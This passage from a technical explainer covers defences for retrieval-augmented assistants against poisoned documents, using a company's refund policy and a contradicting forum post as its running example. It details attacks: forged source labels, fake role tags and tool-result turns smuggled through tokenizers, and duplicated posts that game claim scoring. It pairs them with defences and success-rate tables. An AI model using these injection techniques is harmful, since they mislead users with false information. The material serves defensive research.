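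If Larkfield's template drops every label, a false publisher name can't influence the model, though it may still get a post past a filter. But then no "public forum" label appears above a post that claims to state official policy. A two-paragraph post can also look like two chunks that agree, and that repetition could make its claim more persuasive.

Labels put the forum's name directly above the false claim. This may help, because Liao and Cao found that the outlet's name had more effect than an authority mentioned in the article. The benefit would probably be smallest for the question about gifts, where the forum post is the only answer available.

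Labels also give a forger a format to copy and a reputation to borrow. Whether they are worth having depends on how often a forgery gets through. Let *a* be the attack's success rate without labels, *b* its success rate under a true label, and *c* its success rate under a forged one. If a share *q* of attackers manage to forge the label, labels reduce the overall success rate when:

(1 − q) × b + q × c < a

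When c is greater than b, this is the same as:

q < (a − b) / (c − b)

In an invented example, an attack succeeds 60% of the time without labels, 30% when its text is labeled with the forum's real name and 80% when it is labeled with Larkfield's. Labels then lower the overall success rate as long as fewer than 60% of attackers can forge them. For a model that relies more heavily on labels, the rates might be 60%, 5% and 95%, and the limit would hardly change, at 61%. But that model would be much safer when labels are accurate and much easier to exploit when they are forged.

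The share *q* depends mostly on which field the template prints. Anyone can type a thread title, so a label made from titles could be worse than none. A domain is harder to forge, because few attackers could make Larkfield's crawler record the wrong one. Even when the field is reliable, an attacker can still imitate the delimiters, because the fake ones go in the text below the label.

A template that labels only some chunks may be the riskiest choice. In LlamaIndex's default format, a forum post with no stored metadata starts with its own text, so an attacker who opens the post with a false source line can reproduce the format of a genuine label exactly. The model would receive the same characters in both cases, so it could not tell them apart.

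## Protecting labels and making answers depend on them

A true label is useful only if it affects the model's answers. But the more a model relies on labels, the more damage a forged one does, so an operator has to make sure the labels are true before making answers depend on them.

### Where the label comes from

The safest label is one that the document's author can't change. Larkfield's staff can keep a list of site addresses and names, and its software can use the address its crawler requested to find the right name in that list, such as "HeadphoneTalk public forum". The lookup should compare the registered domain, because a search for "larkfield" anywhere in the address would also accept lookalike domains.

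Protecting source labels can fail if the system looks for a missing label in the passage itself. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a misinformation filter that gives each passage a trust weight based on its web domain. If a passage has no stored address, the code searches its text for one. A forum post with no stored address could therefore mention a Wikipedia page and apparently receive Wikipedia's weight of 0.90 instead of the 0.40 given to unknown sources. Treating the source as unknown would be safer.

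### Escaping and marking untrusted text

The text under a correct label can still imitate the start of another chunk. The usual remedy is to search each chunk for delimiter strings and delete them, replace them with a placeholder or change their characters slightly. If Larkfield's template begins each label with "Source:", the augmenter could put an extra character before any line of a post that begins the same way. The filter has to catch every spelling that the model might accept as a delimiter, and Choi and colleagues found that models accept imitations that a parser would reject.

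Spotlighting, a method that Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2024, marks untrusted text by surrounding it with delimiters, inserting a special character between all its words, or encoding the whole passage. The prompt then tells the model that anything marked this way is data. Marking every word is safer than marking only the edges because an attacker can't fake the end of the passage with a single string. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of a dozen published defenses, including Spotlighting, and got past most of them. Like role tags, Spotlighting is meant to keep the model from following commands in the text, not from believing false claims in it.

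### Stopping text from becoming control tokens

An attacker can also imitate role tags. Each tag is a string in the chat template, and the tokenizer (the software that turns text into tokens) converts it into a reserved numeric identifier. The strings are public for open-weight models. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) points out that tokenizers usually convert such a string wherever it occurs, including inside a retrieved document. The model then can't distinguish a tag in a forum post from one that the application wrote.

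Their fix changes only how the software prepares the prompt:

1. The software copies the tokenizer and empties the table that links control strings to reserved identifiers. The copy splits ordinary text as before but can't produce those identifiers.
2. It fills in the chat template with placeholders where the messages will go.
3. It finds the control strings that the template wrote and inserts their identifiers directly.
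4. It runs everything else, including the messages, through the copied tokenizer.

A control string in a forum post then reaches the model with every character intact, but as ordinary text.

The researchers checked 256 popular chat tokenizers. In all of them, a string in a user's message could produce a reserved identifier. Developers are often advised to turn on a setting meant to stop this, but 56.6% of the tokenizers were still vulnerable with it on, because it covers only tokens that the model's publisher has marked as special. It most often missed markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning, which search agents depend on. The setting failed for 85% of Qwen's tokenizers and for none of Meta's, Google's or OpenAI's.

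Yang and colleagues tested the defense on five open-weight models with 296 ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative. They added the same command to each text and changed only the markers in front of it. The table shows the percentage of times the models obeyed the command.

| What came before the command | No defense | Strings deleted | Strings replaced by a placeholder | Strings rewritten in similar characters | Nameless tokenization |
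|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Misspelled role tags | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Fake user turn | 99.9 | 74.6 | 77.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Fake system turn | 46.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| Fake tool result | 33.1 | 34.0 | 64.4 | 23.8 | 7.4 |

Nameless tokenization did little to protect against fake user turns. Once the tags were plain text, they worked about as well as misspelled tags, so most of their effect came from looking like a boundary. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that style can outweigh the role tag.

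The new method helped most with fake tool results, but only two of the models have a tool role, and nearly all the improvement came from Qwen3.8-27B, which went from 66.2% to 14.5%. The method made fake system turns more effective. That attack puts the command in a fake system turn and then opens an empty user turn. Without the reserved identifiers, the command stays inside the user turn that the model is answering, which may be why the models followed it more often.

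The results were better when the system prompt also told the model to treat the user's message as data. With that instruction alone, a plain command succeeded 4% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 0% in Ministral-3-8B, but a fake user turn still succeeded 98% and 99% of the time. Adding nameless tokenization lowered the fake turn's success rate to 50% and 23%. Neither measure helped GPT-OSS-20B.

The method barely reduced accuracy on tasks without attacks, from 89.1% with standard tokenization to 88.9%. The simpler filters had a similarly small effect on those tasks, but they damage documents that discuss control strings. Models asked to copy, count or redact such strings were right 60% of the time with nameless tokenization and at most 24% with a filter.

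Training can give more protection than the tokenizer. Yang and colleagues also tested a model trained with ASIDE, a method that makes a model represent instructions and data differently. No attack on it succeeded more than 0.3% of the time, but its accuracy on ordinary tasks was 75%, compared with 86% for a similar model without ASIDE.

None of this protects a line beginning "Source:", because that line is ordinary text. A developer could give source labels their own control tokens, which no document could then produce. The model would still need training to treat those tokens differently from text that only looks similar.

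### Signing labels

Digital signatures can protect labels made of ordinary text. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, proposes wrapping every segment of a prompt in a signed tag, called a fence. For the forum chunk, it would work like this:

1. Larkfield's software writes the metadata, which gives the chunk's type, its trust rating ("untrusted"), its source and the time.
2. It joins the metadata to the chunk's text and computes a hash, a short code that changes if any character changes.
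3. It signs the hash with a private key and puts the signature in the tag.
4. Before the prompt goes to the model, a separate program called the gateway recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If any fence fails, the gateway rejects the whole prompt.
5. The model receives the fenced text, along with instructions on how to treat each rating.

Peh suggests fencing documents when they enter the index and keeping the metadata when the software splits them into chunks. Any change to the text invalidates a signature, so the software would have to sign each chunk separately.

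Peh tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on restaurant reviews, some of which ended in a fake system note asking for a rating of 100. The models obeyed the note in 260 of 300 attempts without fences and in none of another 300 with them. But only the fenced prompts began with rules, including one never to treat untrusted content as commands, so the rules alone might account for the whole improvement. The signatures can't have contributed, because these attacks didn't include forged fences for the gateway to catch. Peh tested a forged fence only once, and the gateway rejected it. Signing and checking took an average of 2.24 milliseconds per request.

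The gateway has two weaknesses that the test didn't cover. If it rejects the whole prompt, a forum member could probably block answers about refunds by posting a fake fence, so it would be better to drop only the offending chunk. The gateway also checks only text it recognizes as a fence, so a misspelled tag might pass as ordinary text. The results for misspelled role tags suggest that a model could still read such a tag as a boundary.

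A valid signature on the forum chunk shows that Larkfield's software attached that label to that text and that nobody has changed either since. The 60-day figure can still be wrong, and if the software copied a false publisher name from the page, the signature would protect the false name too. The model can't check signatures itself, so signing works only if the gateway rejects invalid ones and the model then takes the ratings into account.

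### Training models to use credibility ratings

Models don't reliably use such ratings. Bronder found that Claude followed false records marked "unchecked" about as often as unmarked ones. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models to use a rating placed before each document.

The researchers started from existing questions with retrieved passages. A search program rated how well each passage matched the question, and they presented this rating (high, medium or low) as the passage's credibility. They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the rated passages and the right answer, and had it write an explanation that referred to the ratings. They then trained Llama-2 and Mistral models to write such explanations.

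In training, then, "credibility" actually meant relevance. The tests used a broader rating that includes the document's age and source:

M = max(R − floor(T / threshold), 1)

credibility = min(M, S)

R is relevance and S is the reliability of the source, both scored from 1 to 3, and T is the document's age. A recent forum post that matches the refund question perfectly has R = 3, but its source is unreliable (S = 1), so its credibility is 1. Larkfield's policy page would normally have a credibility of 3, but if it were twice as old as the threshold, its credibility would also fall to 1, even if the policy were still in force.

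One of the tests had 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, on which random guessing would score 25%. In the hardest version, three-quarters of the articles were fake and had correctly low ratings.

| Model | No ratings | Ratings in the prompt | Trained to use ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |

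Ratings helped the two Llama models very little until they were trained to use them, but ChatGPT's score rose from 23.1% to 40.8% without special training. The table overstates the effect of learning about credibility, because a Llama-2-7B model trained on similar data without ratings scored 38% when the prompt included ratings (42% in an appendix). That is not far below the 44.2% scored by the model trained with ratings.

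The method depends on the quality of the ratings. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need several documents, the trained 7B model answered 34% correctly with the search program's ratings and 63% with perfect ones. But the perfect ratings were high for passages containing the evidence and low for everything else, so they also showed the model where to look. More accurate source labels would probably help less than these perfect ratings did.

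### Reducing attention to weak sources

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, avoid training by changing the model's attention directly. A language model has hundreds of attention heads, components that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The weights in each head add up to 1. CrAM first rescales the documents' credibility scores to run from 0 to 1:

s̄ = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

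It multiplies the attention on each document by that document's s̄, but not the attention on the rest of the prompt, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

In the refund example, suppose the policy chunk scores 10 and the forum chunk scores 1, which rescale to 1 and 0. If a head gave 0.30 of its attention to the policy chunk, 0.50 to the forum chunk and 0.20 to the rest of the prompt, these become 0.30, 0 and 0.20. Dividing by their sum gives 0.60, 0 and 0.40, so the forum chunk no longer contributes to this head's output.

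The lowest-scored document always gets zero, even if the scores are 10 and 9. If whatever produced the scores gave the forum post 8 and the policy page 7, the method would remove the policy page from these heads and make the wrong answer more likely. (When all the scores are equal, the formula divides by zero, so the software needs a separate rule.)

CrAM changes only the attention heads that contribute most to wrong answers. To find them, the researchers took 100 questions, each with a false document among genuine ones, blocked attention to the false document in one head at a time, and measured how much less likely the wrong answer became. Changing every head instead lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 64.4% to 51.5%.

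The table shows accuracy on TriviaQA. In all but the first column, the prompt started with four genuine documents and one false one. GPT-3.5 produced the credibility scores, except in the last column, where the researchers scored every genuine document 10 and every false document 1.

| Model | Four genuine documents only | False document added | Scores shown in prompt | Low-scored documents removed | CrAM | CrAM with perfect scores |
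|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 55.3% | 25.0% | 29.7% | 49.5% | 52.1% | 52.9% |
| Llama2-13B | 62.5% | 28.0% | 20.5% | 54.4% | 56.2% | 59.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 64.3% | 36.8% | 49.5% | 57.7% | 62.2% | 64.4% |

A single false document roughly halved the accuracy of two of the models, and CrAM recovered most of the loss. Removing documents with low scores did nearly as well, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals, which CrAM needs in order to change the model's attention. CrAM also takes up to 43 minutes to set up for each set of questions.

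Bad scores did more harm on another question set, Natural Questions, where Llama3-8B was right 36.9% of the time with perfect scores and 30.7% of the time with scores from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had to judge each document from its own knowledge, so it would have no basis for choosing between Larkfield's 30 days and the forum's 60. A score based on the source label would work much better in that case.

Newer methods produce or use the scores differently. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates a document's credibility from how well it agrees with the others, then applies the estimates either from outside the model or by changing its attention. This needs no labels, but several copies of one false post would presumably raise each other's scores by agreeing. *ReliableRAG* (2026) selects the five most reliable chains of reasoning instead of whole documents. It uses scores from a model,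 and the same perfect scores of 10 and 1 as an upper limit.

### Adding sources to pretraining

Ahdritz and Kleiman suggested that models struggle with sources because most pretraining text comes without its web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain above its text for the first 90% of training. They trained the models to predict only the text, not the domain. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the models would also work without them.

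A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for one trained the standard way. The standard model needed 50% more text to catch up. (The researchers ran each experiment only once because of the cost.)

Placing a web address before the question also changed the trained model's scores. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% with 4chan's. The researchers also invented an address to suit each benchmark, such as factquizmaster.com. These raised the trained model's average score by 0.5 points and the standard model's by only 0.1.

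This supports the idea that pretraining can make a model more responsive to sources. But the address in these tests indicated what kind of text the model should write, and the model didn't have to choose between two labeled chunks that disagreed. The training benefit may not involve learning which sources are reliable, because experiments with scrambled addresses suggest that the metadata mainly serves to group documents from the same source. A model that responds to an invented address would presumably respond to a forged label too.

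Developers have since taken up the idea. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that only detailed metadata speeds up training, matching with 60 billion tokens the performance that otherwise takes 100 billion, while broad categories make no noticeable difference. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose training documents begin with their type, language, subject area and source. *MAPLE* (2026) comes closer to testing how labels affect answers. It uses questions whose correct answer depends on the country, and finds that including sources in pretraining adds a "modest but consistent benefit" beyond that of giving the metadata with the question.

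### Scoring claims outside the model

Software can also weigh the sources before the model sees anything. MIRAGE treats each retrieved sentence as a claim. A small language model compares similar claims from different passages and decides whether they support or contradict each other. Each claim then gets a score:

score = log(1 + n) + 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × match

Here n is the number of claims that support it, "trust" is the weight of its web domain, and "match" is how well its passage fits the question, relative to the best passage. The trust weights are fixed at 0.90 for Wikipedia, 0.80 for government and university sites, 0.70 for major news outlets, 0.50 for ordinary .com addresses and 0.20 for forums.

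Suppose Larkfield's policy page is at a .com address and fits the question slightly less well than the forum post:

| Claim | n | Trust | Match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, policy page | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 60 days, one forum post | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 60 days, with a second post agreeing | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

With one passage on each side, the domain weight ranks the policy page above the forum post. A second post reverses the order, because one supporting claim adds 0.69 and the largest possible difference in trust adds only 0.35. The second post can even come from the same forum, since the software counts support from any other passage. Eletter and colleagues chose these weights so that one trusted source can't override agreement among many. That makes sense for general knowledge, where independent sources tend to agree on the truth, but it is the wrong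 rule for Larkfield's refund period, which only Larkfield decides.

The code recognizes a forum by the word "forum" in its address. If HeadphoneTalk used a .com address without that word, its trust weight would be 0.50, the same as Larkfield's. The single post would then score 0.55, higher than the policy page.

After scoring, MIRAGE removes claims one at a time to find a set that scores well and doesn't contradict itself. Given the original two chunks, MIRAGE would keep the 30-day claim and drop the 60-day one, assuming the small model detects the contradiction. Finally, it checks that the surviving claims come from at least two domains. If the search had found nothing else, the 30-day claim would fail this check, and the assistant would have to answer from its own knowledge, which probably doesn't include Larkfield's policy. A false claim posted on two different forums could pass the same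 check.

The method did well on the general questions it was designed for. Eletter and colleagues took passages from web searches and had GPT-4o-mini insert errors. They scored long answers for factual accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over four sets of questions. These are the results when GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers:

| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| All genuine | 85.3 | 87.6 |
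| Half altered | 53.9 | 83.4 |
| All altered | 39.9 | 78.0 |

Without retrieval, the model scored 75.9. When all the passages were altered, the final check blocked every query, so the 78.0 score comes from the model's own knowledge and a more cautious prompt. The check blocked about half the queries when half the passages were altered, and 13% when all were genuine.

The check may have had an unfair advantage. The instructions for altering passages forbade web addresses in the new text. If the altered passages also lost their stored addresses, they would all count as coming from one unknown domain and fail the check regardless of their content. No experiment removed only the trust weights, so it isn't clear whether they contributed anything. The extra computation was small, averaging 55 to 128 comparisons per question, and the main model still wrote only one answer.

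*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives the source much more influence by multiplying instead of adding:

score = similarity × source weight

In a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 48% to 72%. If Larkfield gave its own pages a weight of 1 and forums 0.3, a policy page with a similarity of 0.80 would score 0.80, and a forum post with a similarity of 0.95 would score about 0.29. Extra copies of the post wouldn't change either score. But if the post were given Larkfield's label, it would score 0.95 and rank first.

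For questions about its own policies, Larkfield could be stricter and give the model only chunks from its own site. The software would then act on the labels, so the model wouldn't need to understand them. If Larkfield wants customers to know about claims made elsewhere, it could keep the forum chunks and check the finished answer instead. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that flags claims that some documents support and others contradict, which should catch an unqualified answer of 60 days.
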